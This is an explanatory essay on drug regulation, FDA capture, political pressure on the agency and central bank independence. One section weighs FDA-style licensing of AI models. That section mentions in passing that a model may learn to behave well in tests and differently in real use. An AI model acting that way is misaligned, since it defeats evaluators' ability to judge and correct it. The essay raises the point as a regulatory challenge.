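A company must get the FDA's approval before it can sell a drug, so it pays for the evidence. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Ordinary regulators often have to beg firms for information or rely on whatever firms choose to submit, but under approval regulation, a firm that withholds information delays its own sales.

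The FDA probably demands stronger evidence than a firm would want for itself before a launch. Firms therefore test more than they otherwise would and use the methods the agency prefers. Most of the cost of approval regulation comes from these trials, long before the FDA makes a decision. In 1982 the biotechnology company Genentech did not ask whether the FDA would accept the outcomes its trial measured, and the FDA rejected its product. Companies learned to put "regulatory affairs" departments at the centre of their business.

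Drug companies still fear the FDA after an approval, because they usually have other products in development. New drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a rich company depends on future approvals. Good standing with reviewers can make approval more likely and faster. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, contrasts drug companies with large technology firms, which can treat fines as a routine business expense. The institute thinks the FDA's "big stick" comes from its ability to stop sales.

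The FDA has much less power over a drug after approving it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies and five years later had completed 26. A company with an approved drug gains little by finishing a study that might reveal a problem, and the FDA would upset doctors and patients by withdrawing a drug they use.

The FDA's gatekeeping power also gives it influence far beyond the United States. A 2007 draft of the introduction to Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* points out that the country was by far the largest drug market and the only major economy without explicit price controls or national health insurance. Drug companies everywhere wanted to sell there, so they designed their research to satisfy the FDA.

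Companies tried to influence the reviewers in return. Kelsey heard that before her time reviewers often had lunch with company representatives at expensive restaurants. Some reviewers left to work for drug companies, which needed the same skills. After repeated calls from Merrell, Kelsey warned in a memo that "another alternative to quitting might be to yield to the pressure". After 1962, officials feared that if they helped companies design trials, they could not judge the results neutrally. So they gave little guidance, and companies often learned what was wrong with a trial only when the FDA turned down the drug. Later officials thought this wasted money and delayed treatments, so they worked with companies much more closely. This was a reasonable response, but it gave the industry more opportunity to influence the FDA.

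### Allies among doctors, scientists and foreign regulators

The AMA wound down its drug testing in the 1950s and stopped awarding its seal. Advertising in its journals then grew rapidly. The FDA no longer had a comparable rival, which helped it meet Carpenter's condition that an autonomous agency be hard to replace. The FDA's strongest supporters were scientists. Melnick (2011), in *Power to the People or to the Professionals?*, credits Carpenter with showing that the FDA built the standards of clinical pharmacologists, who study how drugs act in patients, into its own procedures. The FDA also built a network of like-minded experts in universities and drug companies.

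The experts had good reason to support the agency. Around the start of the Second World War, FDA scientists published advice on trial design under the AMA council's name, with a note that it was "not a regulation". Louis Lasagna, a clinical pharmacologist, told Kefauver's hearings that properly controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". After 1962 companies had to produce such studies, which required people with Lasagna's training. Kwak argues that regulators come to think like the people they meet. Here company scientists may instead have come to think like the regulators, since they shared professional standards with the officials who judged their drugs.

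The public knew the FDA as the agency that had stopped thalidomide. Peter Barton Hutt, its chief counsel in the early 1970s, boasted of introducing himself to drug manufacturers as representing "the agency that protects small children and pregnant women". Carpenter notes that politicians, doctors and drug companies strengthened this protective image by invoking it when it suited their aims. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Germany, Japan and dozens of other places modelled themselves on the FDA. China did much the same from 2015.

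These audiences helped protect the agency in Congress. Drug companies complained of its "dilatory tactics", and conservative and libertarian economists opposed the 1962 law outright, but the former employee in Asterisk describes the opposition as politically divided. Any politician who wanted to weaken the FDA had to argue against its scientific supporters and contend with the memory of thalidomide. But Congress was creating safety and environmental regulators in the same period, so a less admired FDA might also have kept its powers. Whittington's *The conquering bureaucracy* takes a less friendly view of the same history, in which regulators "entrenched and extended their own power".

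### Does caution cost lives?

Critics of the FDA argue that its caution kills people. In the 1970s they pointed to a "drug lag", because new medicines often reached Europeans before Americans. When the agency approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings. Deaths caused by delaying a good drug are harder to see, because the patients die of diseases they already had and their families may never learn that a treatment existed. An agency that depends on its reputation will therefore fear approving a harmful drug more than delaying a good one. Cancer and AIDS patients later drew attention to the harm of delay by campaigning for faster access.

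Whether another year of trials is worthwhile depends on how likely the drug is to be dangerous. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it is safe, but has a 5 per cent chance of being a poison that would kill 10,000 people before doctors noticed. The extra year would lead to 950 deaths on average and prevent 500, so the agency should approve the drug now. If the chance is 20 per cent, the year would lead to 800 deaths and prevent 2,000. Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about how often drugs are dangerous and how much an extra year of testing would reveal.

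Critics also argue that costly trials favour large firms. The AI Now Institute, which supports stronger regulation of AI, calls the FDA "a clear example" of how regulatory hurdles reduce competition. Stigler argued that industries seek such barriers from regulators, but large firms may benefit from them without ever influencing the agency. Reviewers have more reason to trust a company with a long record of sound applications, so it may get a faster decision than a newcomer. Market concentration alone therefore cannot show that the FDA was captured, though it still harms patients if it raises prices or keeps out better drugs.

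The FDA's defenders reply that approval rules created much of the evidence that critics use to say that a drug is good. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, author of *Dangerous Times* (2018), for the point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that can sell a drug on testimonials has little reason to pay for a trial that may show the drug is useless. The best evidence for this is the review of older drugs, in which dozens of companies could not produce two acceptable studies of drugs they had sold for years, even when their sales depended on it. The FDA both set the standard and judged whether companies met it, but two controlled studies were not much to ask for a drug already in wide use.

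The FDA made drug companies adopt the controlled trial, a method that scientists already had. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill published his randomised test of streptomycin against tuberculosis in 1948, but one expert estimated in 1951 that 45 per cent of clinical trials had no control group. Junod concedes that in the early 1960s the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, knew more about good trials than the FDA did.

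The former employee writing in Asterisk gives a "qualified 'yes'" to the charges that the FDA has delayed treatments, been too conservative and made drug development needlessly expensive. But the writer says the drug lag has gone and the FDA has been the world's fastest reviewer in recent years, partly because user fees from drug companies pay for staff. If so, much of the delay came from having too few reviewers rather than from requiring approval. The critics' case remains strongest for patients with fatal diseases and no other treatment, for whom waiting is the greater risk.

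### An FDA for AI?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The researcher Gary Marcus proposed a regime like the FDA's, and current bills to license AI models have revived the idea. Carpenter, who had spent decades studying the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison. They concluded in 2024 that the conditions for effective approval regulation of frontier models might not yet exist, though they did not think such regulation impossible.

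The first difficulty is that an AI model, unlike a drug, can change after its release. A drug is a particular molecule, so results from thousands of patients can be combined. Developers or customers can train a model further or connect it to other software, so results from one version may not apply to the next, and it is unclear how much change makes a new product that needs a new approval. A model can also be dangerous before it is sold. A failed drug usually goes unused, but thieves could steal an unreleased model and use it. A regulator might therefore need to approve large training runs, or the data centres that carry them out, as well as public releases.

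The odds of harm are also much harder to estimate for AI than for drugs. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, can measure it, and have statistical models of how often it occurs. With AI, experts may be able to name a possible disaster without being able to put a probability on it, which is known as Knightian uncertainty. Some harms may be ones that nobody has imagined. Without these probabilities, a regulator can't calculate whether a delay would prevent more harm than it causes.

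Red-teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but they mostly look for problems they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn that a model may learn to behave well in tests and differently in use, a problem that chemical compounds do not pose.

Most drugs can harm only the people who take them, but an AI system could harm people who have never used it, including people in other countries, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. One country's approval system would offer limited protection if developers could build the same AI elsewhere, so Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters far more for AI than for medicines. Some drugs, such as vaccines and other biologics, also carry risks that can spread, but infectious disease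 specialists know many of the warning signs.

The FDA also relies on doctors, hospitals and insurers, who can see which drugs patients use and can refuse to prescribe or pay for them. No equivalent profession oversees companies that build AI models into their products. Governments also have few AI inspectors, whereas American banking agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

Some features of drug regulation could carry over to AI. If training frontier models remains so expensive that only a few firms can do it, a regulator could keep track of those firms, and the owners of large data centres could report unusually big training runs. Rules could require each firm to have a compliance department, which would produce records and make the firm easier to inspect. Governments could also collect reports of AI accidents, as the FDA does for side effects, although the FDA's reports took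 decades to become useful.

Carpenter and Ezell put most of their hope in regulators learning gradually. American drug law began with inspections and seizures, then added safety reviews and proof of effectiveness as the science of testing improved. AI regulators could likewise learn what to measure from registration and reporting rules before they get the power to refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that countries must compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation, but it tightened over time, and many observers now consider it stricter.

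The AI Now Institute would apply FDA-style approval to particular uses of AI, where testers can define "safe" and "effective", rather than to general-purpose models. For those models, it would start by requiring documentation and look to how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. It also wants regulators to ask whether AI products work, a question policy debates have neglected in favour of safety. The institute asks whether the kind of licensing Microsoft lobbied for would bring real scrutiny or help established companies. The FDA's history gives some reason for concern, since approval can favour established firms even when the regulator is honest.

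Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a serious weakness in gradual learning. Congress strengthened drug law after disasters that the country could survive and study. If an AI disaster were bad enough, there might be no chance to correct the law afterwards, and they accept that the most catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start. Those rules would have to come before regulators had the kind of reliable tests that the FDA's authority came to depend on.

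## User fees, patient groups and political pressure at the FDA

By the 1980s drug companies and patients both wanted the FDA to work faster, but Congress had not paid for enough reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 funded more staff by charging the companies fees, but it also gave the industry a regular say in how fast the agency works.

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

User fees are payments from regulated firms that fund the agency regulating them. A drug company pays one fee when it applies for approval and another each year for every prescription drug it has on the market. The FDA pools the money, so no company pays for its own reviewer. A formula in the law fixes the yearly total and the FDA sets its rates to raise that amount, so the agency does not earn more by approving more drugs.

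In return, the agency promised to finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline. Reviewers had six months for "priority" drugs, those expected to improve markedly on existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest, cut to ten after 1997. The FDA could meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, but missing too many deadlines could cost it tens of millions of dollars for staff, as Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They describe the law as a bargain in which the agency got more staff, while drug companies and disease advocates expected quicker approvals.

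The law lapses every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate the fees, deadlines and other goals with the industry's trade associations, and consult patient and consumer groups separately. Congress then receives the negotiated commitments in a letter that accompanies the fee bill. It has renewed the law six times, most recently in 2022. The current version expires on 30 September 2027, and BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade association, points out that the FDA would lose its authority to collect fees if Congress didn't renew it by then. The agency's reserve in late 2025 would have lasted about eleven and a half weeks. Members of Congress who dislike the terms therefore have to reopen a nearly finished deal as the expiry date approaches.

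In the year to September 2025, fees paid for 77 per cent of the FDA's spending on drug review, or $1.36 billion out of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. The law limits how far Congress can shift the cost to companies by allowing the FDA to collect fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug review, based on what it spent in 1997 and adjusted for rising costs. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million and the agency spent $399 million, so taxpayer spending could have fallen by more than a quarter without putting the fees at risk.

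User fees make the FDA dependent on the industry as a whole more than on any single company. They are most likely to affect what the agency pays attention to. On-time reviews are easy to count, and companies ask about them every five years when the fees are renegotiated, whereas the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

In March 2008, when fees paid for about half of drug review, Carpenter published a study of the deadlines with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They reasoned that if reviewers were rushing, drugs approved in the two months before a deadline should have more problems later than drugs approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or acquired a "black box" warning, the strongest on an American drug label. They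 found such problems in 14 per cent of the drugs approved just before a deadline and 3 per cent of the others.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the study's numbers. A senior official, Douglas Throckmorton, also objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The study had put fewer than a third of its drugs in that group, so the two sides evidently disagreed about which approvals counted.

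Carpenter published revised figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a severe problem, against 5 per cent of 226 others. He admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings, said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" itself, and put his raw data online. The corrections cut the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. That gap rests on about 13 drugs with severe problems in the first group and 11 in the second, so a handful of further mistakes could change the result a good deal.

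In 2012 Carpenter and new co-authors studied the question again with more data. They first showed that the deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. After 1992 a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. Drugs reviewed before 1992 show no such peak. The researchers then compared 337 drugs from the deadline era. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with the rest. The researchers suspected that deadlines did the most harm to the last stage of review, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing risks. The deadlines that patient groups had wanted may therefore have made reviews less careful in a way those groups did not expect.

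In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reworked the 2012 analysis. They reported clear errors in the data and missing variables, and after they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the first study, so the agency was defending its own record, just as Carpenter was defending his finding.

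International evidence suggests that regulators do rush approvals, but that user fees are not the only cause. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators approved 18.64 per cent of all drugs in December, more than double the average for other months, and also bunched approvals at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. Formal review deadlines differ between countries and would not produce a December peak, so the economists concluded that officials were hurrying to finish pending work before holidays and the ends of months and years.

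One study estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. It could not measure how many patients gained from getting a drug sooner, so it could not show whether the public lost overall. Without that evidence, it is harder to claim that the 1992 user-fee deal captured the FDA, because many patients, as well as the companies, wanted faster decisions and got them.

### AIDS activists and accelerated approval

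At first, the patients who pushed hardest for faster access to drugs were independent of the drug companies. ACT UP, a protest group founded in New York in 1987, brought around a thousand people to the FDA's headquarters in October 1988 to demand earlier access to experimental AIDS drugs. Its members taught themselves how clinical trials work and argued with government scientists about trial design. They were just as hostile to the drug industry as to the government. In September 1989, several of them chained themselves to a balcony in the New York Stock Exchange to protest the price of AZT, then the only approved AIDS drug. Its maker cut the price by a fifth within days.

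Some of these activists later asked the FDA to slow down. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, urged the agency to require a much larger trial of the new HIV drug saquinavir before approving it. Its members feared that quick approvals were leaving patients with drugs nobody understood. Other activists disagreed furiously. When activists like these told the FDA that a drug was worth the risk, officials had good reason to think that patients believed it.

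The FDA's main concession was accelerated approval, introduced in 1992. It lets a company win approval by showing that a drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as tumour size that is "reasonably likely" to predict that patients will live longer or feel better. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit while the drug is on sale. The FDA's main drug centre approved 307 drugs this way between 1992 and 2023, according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the health department's internal watchdog, HHS OIG.

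The weak point of accelerated approval is the follow-up trial meant to confirm that the drug works. In 2022 the inspector general found that more than a third of the accelerated approvals still awaiting confirmation were past the date originally planned for it. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, had spent over $18 billion on these overdue drugs in four years. The maker of a drug meant to prevent premature birth refused to withdraw it after it failed its follow-up trial in 2019, and the FDA did not remove it until 2023.

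### Eteplirsen and aducanumab

Patient groups have since become larger, more professional and more dependent on company money. In 2017, Matthew McCoy and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that at least 83 per cent of 104 of the largest American groups took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. People with a fatal disease will usually want a new drug whoever funds their group, so the money does not show that companies control these groups. But it makes their support harder for the FDA to interpret, because a group that depends on a company is less likely than ACT UP was to attack that company's prices or ask for a longer trial.

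Eteplirsen was a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which boys' muscles waste away because their bodies make almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. Its maker, Sarepta, had tested it on only a dozen boys. Families campaigned hard for approval, and some of their organisations had taken money from Sarepta. In April 2016 the FDA asked an advisory committee of outside experts whether the drug raised dystrophin enough to make a benefit reasonably likely. The committee voted no, by 8 to 6 according to the inspector general and 7 to 6 according to news reports at the time. The six who voted yes mostly cited the patients' testimony, and three of them were consumer or patient representatives.

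The FDA's review team also concluded that the rise in dystrophin was too small. The head of the drug centre, Janet Woodcock, overruled them, arguing that the disease was fatal, that no other therapy existed, and that without approval Sarepta would run out of money for research on this and similar drugs. The director of the office that led the review filed a formal dispute, accusing Woodcock of making clear that she would approve the drug whatever the team found. The commissioner upheld her decision. Eight years later Sarepta still had not confirmed that eteplirsen helps patients. Meanwhile, the agency gave accelerated approval to three more Duchenne drugs with similar effects. A reviewer of one of them doubted the evidence but felt bound by the earlier decisions.

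Biogen's aducanumab was meant to slow Alzheimer's disease by clearing amyloid plaques, clumps of protein in the brain. The company stopped two identical trials early after an interim analysis suggested they would fail. The complete data then showed a benefit in one trial but not the other, and Biogen asked the FDA for guidance. In November 2020 the agency asked its advisory committee four questions.

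| Question to the committee | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the successful trial, taken alone, give strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on amyloid plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering everything, can the successful trial serve as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

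The FDA's statisticians also opposed approving aducanumab. Some of its other scientists wanted to grant ordinary approval, while three senior directors preferred accelerated approval because they thought that reducing plaque was reasonably likely to slow decline. The FDA granted accelerated approval in June 2021. It had never asked the committee about that option, and three members resigned in protest. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research, finds that the agency usually follows its committees and is mostly more cautious when it departs from them. The FDA was less cautious than its committees when it approved eteplirsen and aducanumab.

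*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) reports the results of an 18-month investigation of aducanumab by two committees of the House of Representatives. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, the committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between FDA and Biogen staff in the year from July 2019. At least 40 were meetings of a joint working group. The inspector general found records of only five meetings in that period. The FDA admitted in its own review that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects".

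In 2022 Medicare restricted coverage of aducanumab to patients in certain clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen stopped selling the drug and abandoned the follow-up trial. HHS OIG reviewed the files of 24 accelerated approvals, ten of them chosen because experts had raised concerns, and found serious problems with three, including eteplirsen and aducanumab. It recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to an internal council for advice. The FDA refused, and HHS OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026.

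### Was aducanumab a case of capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts from a specific public interest. For aducanumab, the law supplies one, because accelerated approval requires an effect reasonably likely to predict a benefit. This standard is loose, since neither Congress nor the FDA has defined "reasonably likely". The statistical reviewer was still able to apply it, and found no compelling link between less plaque and better health.

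There is also good evidence that the FDA shifted in Biogen's favour. It set aside the analysis that Biogen had planned, ran a new one on a different outcome and approved the drug on that basis. The strongest defence of the approval came in 2023, when a follow-up trial confirmed that lecanemab, a similar plaque-clearing drug that Biogen helped to develop, benefits patients. The senior directors' theory was therefore reasonable, though this does not show that aducanumab itself worked.

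The evidence for the charge does not show that Biogen's own efforts caused the shift. Biogen wanted approval and worked closely with the agency to get it, but according to the inspector general, the switch to accelerated approval came from the FDA, and the directors who made it cited patients' unmet need. The Alzheimer's Association, the largest patient group, had pressed for approval while taking donations from Biogen, but it also called the price of $56,000 a year unacceptable. Eteplirsen shows that the FDA would overrule its reviewers for desperate patients even when the company seeking approval was small.

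The FDA's handling of aducanumab was certainly responsive to patients, and there is strong reason to suspect capture as well. The two are hard to separate because Biogen and the patients wanted the same decision, and Biogen was paying some of the people who spoke for the patients. The FDA could have found out more by asking its advisory committee about accelerated approval and keeping proper records of its meetings with Biogen.

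### Orders from above

Politicians have also overridden the FDA directly. In 2011 its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, concluded that girls of any age could safely buy Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered her to refuse, the first time a health secretary had publicly overruled the agency on a drug. The law gives the power to approve drugs to the secretary, who delegates it to the FDA, so Sebelius could say she was using her own authority. In a case brought by campaigners for reproductive rights, a federal judge ruled in 2013 that the order was politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. The Obama administration dropped its appeal, so the FDA's decision prevailed.

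During the pandemic the pressure came from President Trump. In March 2020 the FDA authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug he had promoted, and it revoked the authorisation in June. In August its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, announced an authorisation for blood plasma from recovered patients on the eve of the Republican convention, and later apologised for overstating the benefit. The agency resisted the pressure better on vaccines. It wanted companies to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after the final dose, which made approval before the November election unlikely. The White House held up the guidance, so the FDA included the standard in papers for its advisory committee, and the White House gave way.

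The drug industry sided with the agency in that dispute. In September 2020 the chief executives of nine vaccine developers had publicly promised not to seek approval without evidence from large trials. They had a commercial reason, since few people would take a vaccine they thought a president had forced through. A regulated industry can protect a regulator from politicians in this way because an FDA approval is worth more to a company if the public trusts it.

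### Who defended the agency in 2025 and 2026?

The FDA lost 3,500 positions, nearly 20 per cent of its workforce, after Trump returned to office, according to *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), by the technology think tank ITIF. Drug review seems to have fared better than the rest of the agency. It used the equivalent of 5,153 full-time workers in the 2025 financial year, up from 5,001, according to the FDA's financial report, although that year includes some months before the cuts. The FDA can spend companies' fees only on drug review, so dismissing reviewers would have saved taxpayers little. The fees probably gave drug review some protection that food inspectors, for example, did not have.

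The fees did not protect individual decisions from political pressure. In April 2025 Sara Brenner, then the FDA's second-in-command, told vaccine officials to delay a widely expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine. The agency approved it the next month with new kinds of restrictions and follow-up requirements. Brenner also helped run a programme of faster reviews for drugs the administration favoured, which legal experts and Democrats in Congress questioned, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026).

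Patients and companies could also obstruct the agency when it became more cautious. In July 2025, after two teenage boys with Duchenne died of liver failure following treatment with a Sarepta gene therapy, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. Families and conservative activists attacked Vinay Prasad, the official in charge. Within days the agency let Sarepta resume supplying boys who could still walk, and Prasad left. He returned in August.

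Marty Makary, Trump's first commissioner of the second term, resigned in May 2026 after 13 months. He had angered drug company executives, vaping lobbyists and anti-abortion groups, who objected to his handling of the abortion pill mifepristone. His abrupt decision to authorise fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes did not keep him in the job. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., reportedly decided to remove him with the White House's approval, according to This Was News' *News on May 12, 2026* (2026). Lobbying was not the only reason to replace Makary, because he had also run the agency badly, with high turnover among senior staff and low morale.

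Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer and friend of Donald Trump Jr., took over temporarily. In August Trump chose a White House aide, Heidi Overton, for the permanent post, then withdrew the nomination in November as support among Senate Republicans wavered. Diamantas resigned effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*), and Kennedy announced that Brenner would replace him. Acting heads need no Senate vote but can usually serve only 210 days. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and some analysts quoted in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term.

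The FDA's old allies achieved little in this period. Doctors and scientists could not prevent the job cuts or the Novavax delay. Senators blocked a White House aide, but the agency then got an acting head with ties to both the White House and Kennedy. The groups Makary had offended saw him removed. Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026) recounts a November 2026 Politico interview in which he accused the White House of caving in to industry lobbyists. He is not a neutral witness to his own removal, but if he is right, the companies did not need to win over the FDA's reviewers, because they could lobby the politicians who could remove its head. A commissioner with for-cause protection, whom the president could dismiss only for a stated reason such as neglect or misconduct, would have been harder for the White House to remove and for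 lobbyists to dislodge.

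## Central banks and the financial industry

The governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, can be removed only for cause, a protection that the FDA's commissioner lacks and that the Supreme Court left in place in *Trump v. Cook*. The Fed sets short-term interest rates, which affect mortgage costs and employment, and it has often set them higher than presidents wanted. It also supervises banks, and bankers are among the strongest defenders of its freedom over interest rates, so the Fed regulates one of its own political allies.

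### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

A government that controls interest rates will be tempted to cut them before an election, because lower rates raise output and employment fairly soon, while most of the rise in prices comes later. The standard economic argument for independent central banks is that even a government with no election to win, and with the same aims as its citizens, will produce too much inflation. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this argument in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it in 1983.

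In the model, π is inflation in per cent, and the best rate is zero. The output gap, *y*, is the percentage by which the economy produces more than its normal level. The government would like the gap to reach some positive level *k*, perhaps because taxes discourage people from working as much as would be good for the country. It tries to minimise this loss:

loss = ½π² + ½λ(*y* − *k*)²

The number λ measures how much the government cares about output compared with inflation. Output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected when they agreed their wages, because labour then costs employers less than they had planned. If πᵉ is the inflation people expect, then *y* = π − πᵉ.

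Suppose *k* is 4, λ is 0.5 and people expect no inflation. If the government delivers none, its loss is 4. If it surprises everyone with inflation of 1.33 per cent, its best choice, output rises by 1.33 per cent and the loss falls to 2.67. The next year people expect 1.33 per cent, and the government's best choice is now 1.78. Expectations keep climbing until they reach 2 per cent, where the harm from any further inflation would cancel the gain in output. Inflation is then 2 per cent, as people expect, so output is back at its normal level and the loss is 6. The loss would have been only 4 if the government could have promised zero inflation and kept its word.

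The same result holds in general. The government chooses π while treating expectations as fixed, which gives π + λ(π − πᵉ − *k*) = 0. When people predict inflation correctly, πᵉ = π, so π = λ*k*. Economists call this amount the inflation bias.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested handing monetary policy to someone who cares less about output than the public does. If the central banker's weight on output (λ) is 0.1, inflation is only 0.4 per cent and output is no lower than before. The public's loss, measured with its own λ of 0.5, falls from 6 to 4.08.

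A banker with a λ of zero would remove the bias entirely, but Rogoff warned that such a banker would handle shocks badly. Suppose an oil shortage cuts output by 3 per cent unless the central bank cushions it. A banker who shares the public's λ of 0.5 lets inflation rise by one point, and output falls by 2 per cent. The banker with a λ of 0.1 lets inflation rise by about a quarter of a point, and output falls by 2.7 per cent, so more people lose their jobs than the public would have chosen. The ideal banker is therefore stricter than the public, but less so when shocks are larger. With these numbers, the best λ is about 0.08 if shocks typically move output by 2 per cent, and about 0.19 if they typically move it by 4.

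Legislators can avoid this trade-off by giving the bank a target. In the simplest version of the model, a bank that shares the public's λ but aims for inflation of −2 per cent ends up at zero, because the bias adds 2 points, and it still responds to shocks as the public wants. *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that such a target does better than Rogoff's strict banker, as long as a shock's effects on employment do not persist. Real targets are positive, but the use of published targets spread quickly after New Zealand reformed its central bank around 1990. The New Zealand government wrote the goal into a contract and left the bank to choose how to meet it. Economists call this instrument independence without goal independence. The arrangement works because a statistics office publishes the inflation rate, so anyone can see whether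 the bank has missed its target.

### Presidents, chancellors and interest rates

The model does not explain why a government that would break a promise about inflation should keep a promise to leave the central bank alone. The economist Bennett McCallum raised this objection, and *Declarations Are Not Enough* (Posen 1995) built a theory on it. A statute cannot protect a central bank for long unless somebody powerful wants it kept.

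The Fed's freedom has risen and fallen while its legal position has changed little. In 1942 it agreed to hold down interest rates on government bonds, capping long-term rates at 2.5 per cent, so that the Treasury could finance the war cheaply. To keep rates there, the Fed had to buy whatever bonds investors wanted to sell, paying with new money, so it could do little about inflation. Prices rose quickly after the Korean War began in 1950, and Fed officials wanted to end the arrangement, but President Truman did not.

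In January 1951 Truman summoned the Fed's whole rate-setting committee to the White House. Afterwards the administration announced that the committee had promised to keep supporting government bond prices. The committee had made no such promise, and Marriner Eccles, a governor and former chairman, gave newspapers the Fed's confidential record of the meeting. Senator Paul Douglas, a former economics professor, defended the Fed in Congress. In March the Treasury and the Fed announced in a one-sentence statement that they had reached an "accord", which left the Fed free to let rates rise without any change in the law. Truman then appointed the Treasury's negotiator, William McChesney Martin, as chairman of the Fed, but Martin turned out to be far more independent than Truman had hoped.

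Arthur Burns, whom Richard Nixon appointed chairman in 1970, had the same legal protection as Martin. Nixon repeatedly told Burns that he wanted low interest rates before the 1972 election, as the economist Burton Abrams later showed from the White House tapes. When Burns resisted, Nixon's aides planted a story that Burns wanted a large pay rise while urging restraint on everyone else, and spread word that the president might enlarge the Fed's board to outvote him. The Fed eased policy, and inflation rose from about 3 per cent in 1972 to about 11 per cent in 1974.

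Nixon's pressure was probably not the whole cause. Oil and food prices jumped in 1973, and Burns believed that powerful unions were driving up prices and that wage and price controls were a better remedy than high interest rates. But in a 1979 lecture he said that the Fed had had the power to stop inflation, and that the political climate had kept it from using that power. Paul Volcker, who became chairman that year, pushed short-term interest rates to nearly 20 per cent. Unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982, and farmers drove their tractors to the Fed's headquarters in protest. Volcker kept his job, and President Reagan reappointed him in 1983, partly because financial markets trusted him. He worked under much the same statute as Burns, but he had public alarm about inflation and Wall Street's confidence behind him.

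West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had even weaker legal protection, since parliament could have rewritten its statute by a simple majority. Public support protected it instead. Germans had lost their savings in the hyperinflation of 1923 and again in the currency reform of 1948, and they credited the central bank with the stable money that followed. In 1956 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer publicly attacked an interest rate rise by the Bundesbank's predecessor, and most of the press took the bank's side. In 1997 the finance minister, Theo Waigel, wanted to revalue the country's gold reserves so that the paper profit would help Germany qualify for the euro. The Bundesbank objected, the public backed it, and Waigel gave way on the timing within days.

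Wachtel quotes Milton Friedman as calling it "highly dubious" that any country had ever had a fully independent central bank. Friedman believed that central banks used their independence only as long as they had no serious conflict with the government. The Volcker years count against a strong version of this claim, though Reagan gave Volcker more support than most presidents would have.

### Do bankers explain low inflation?

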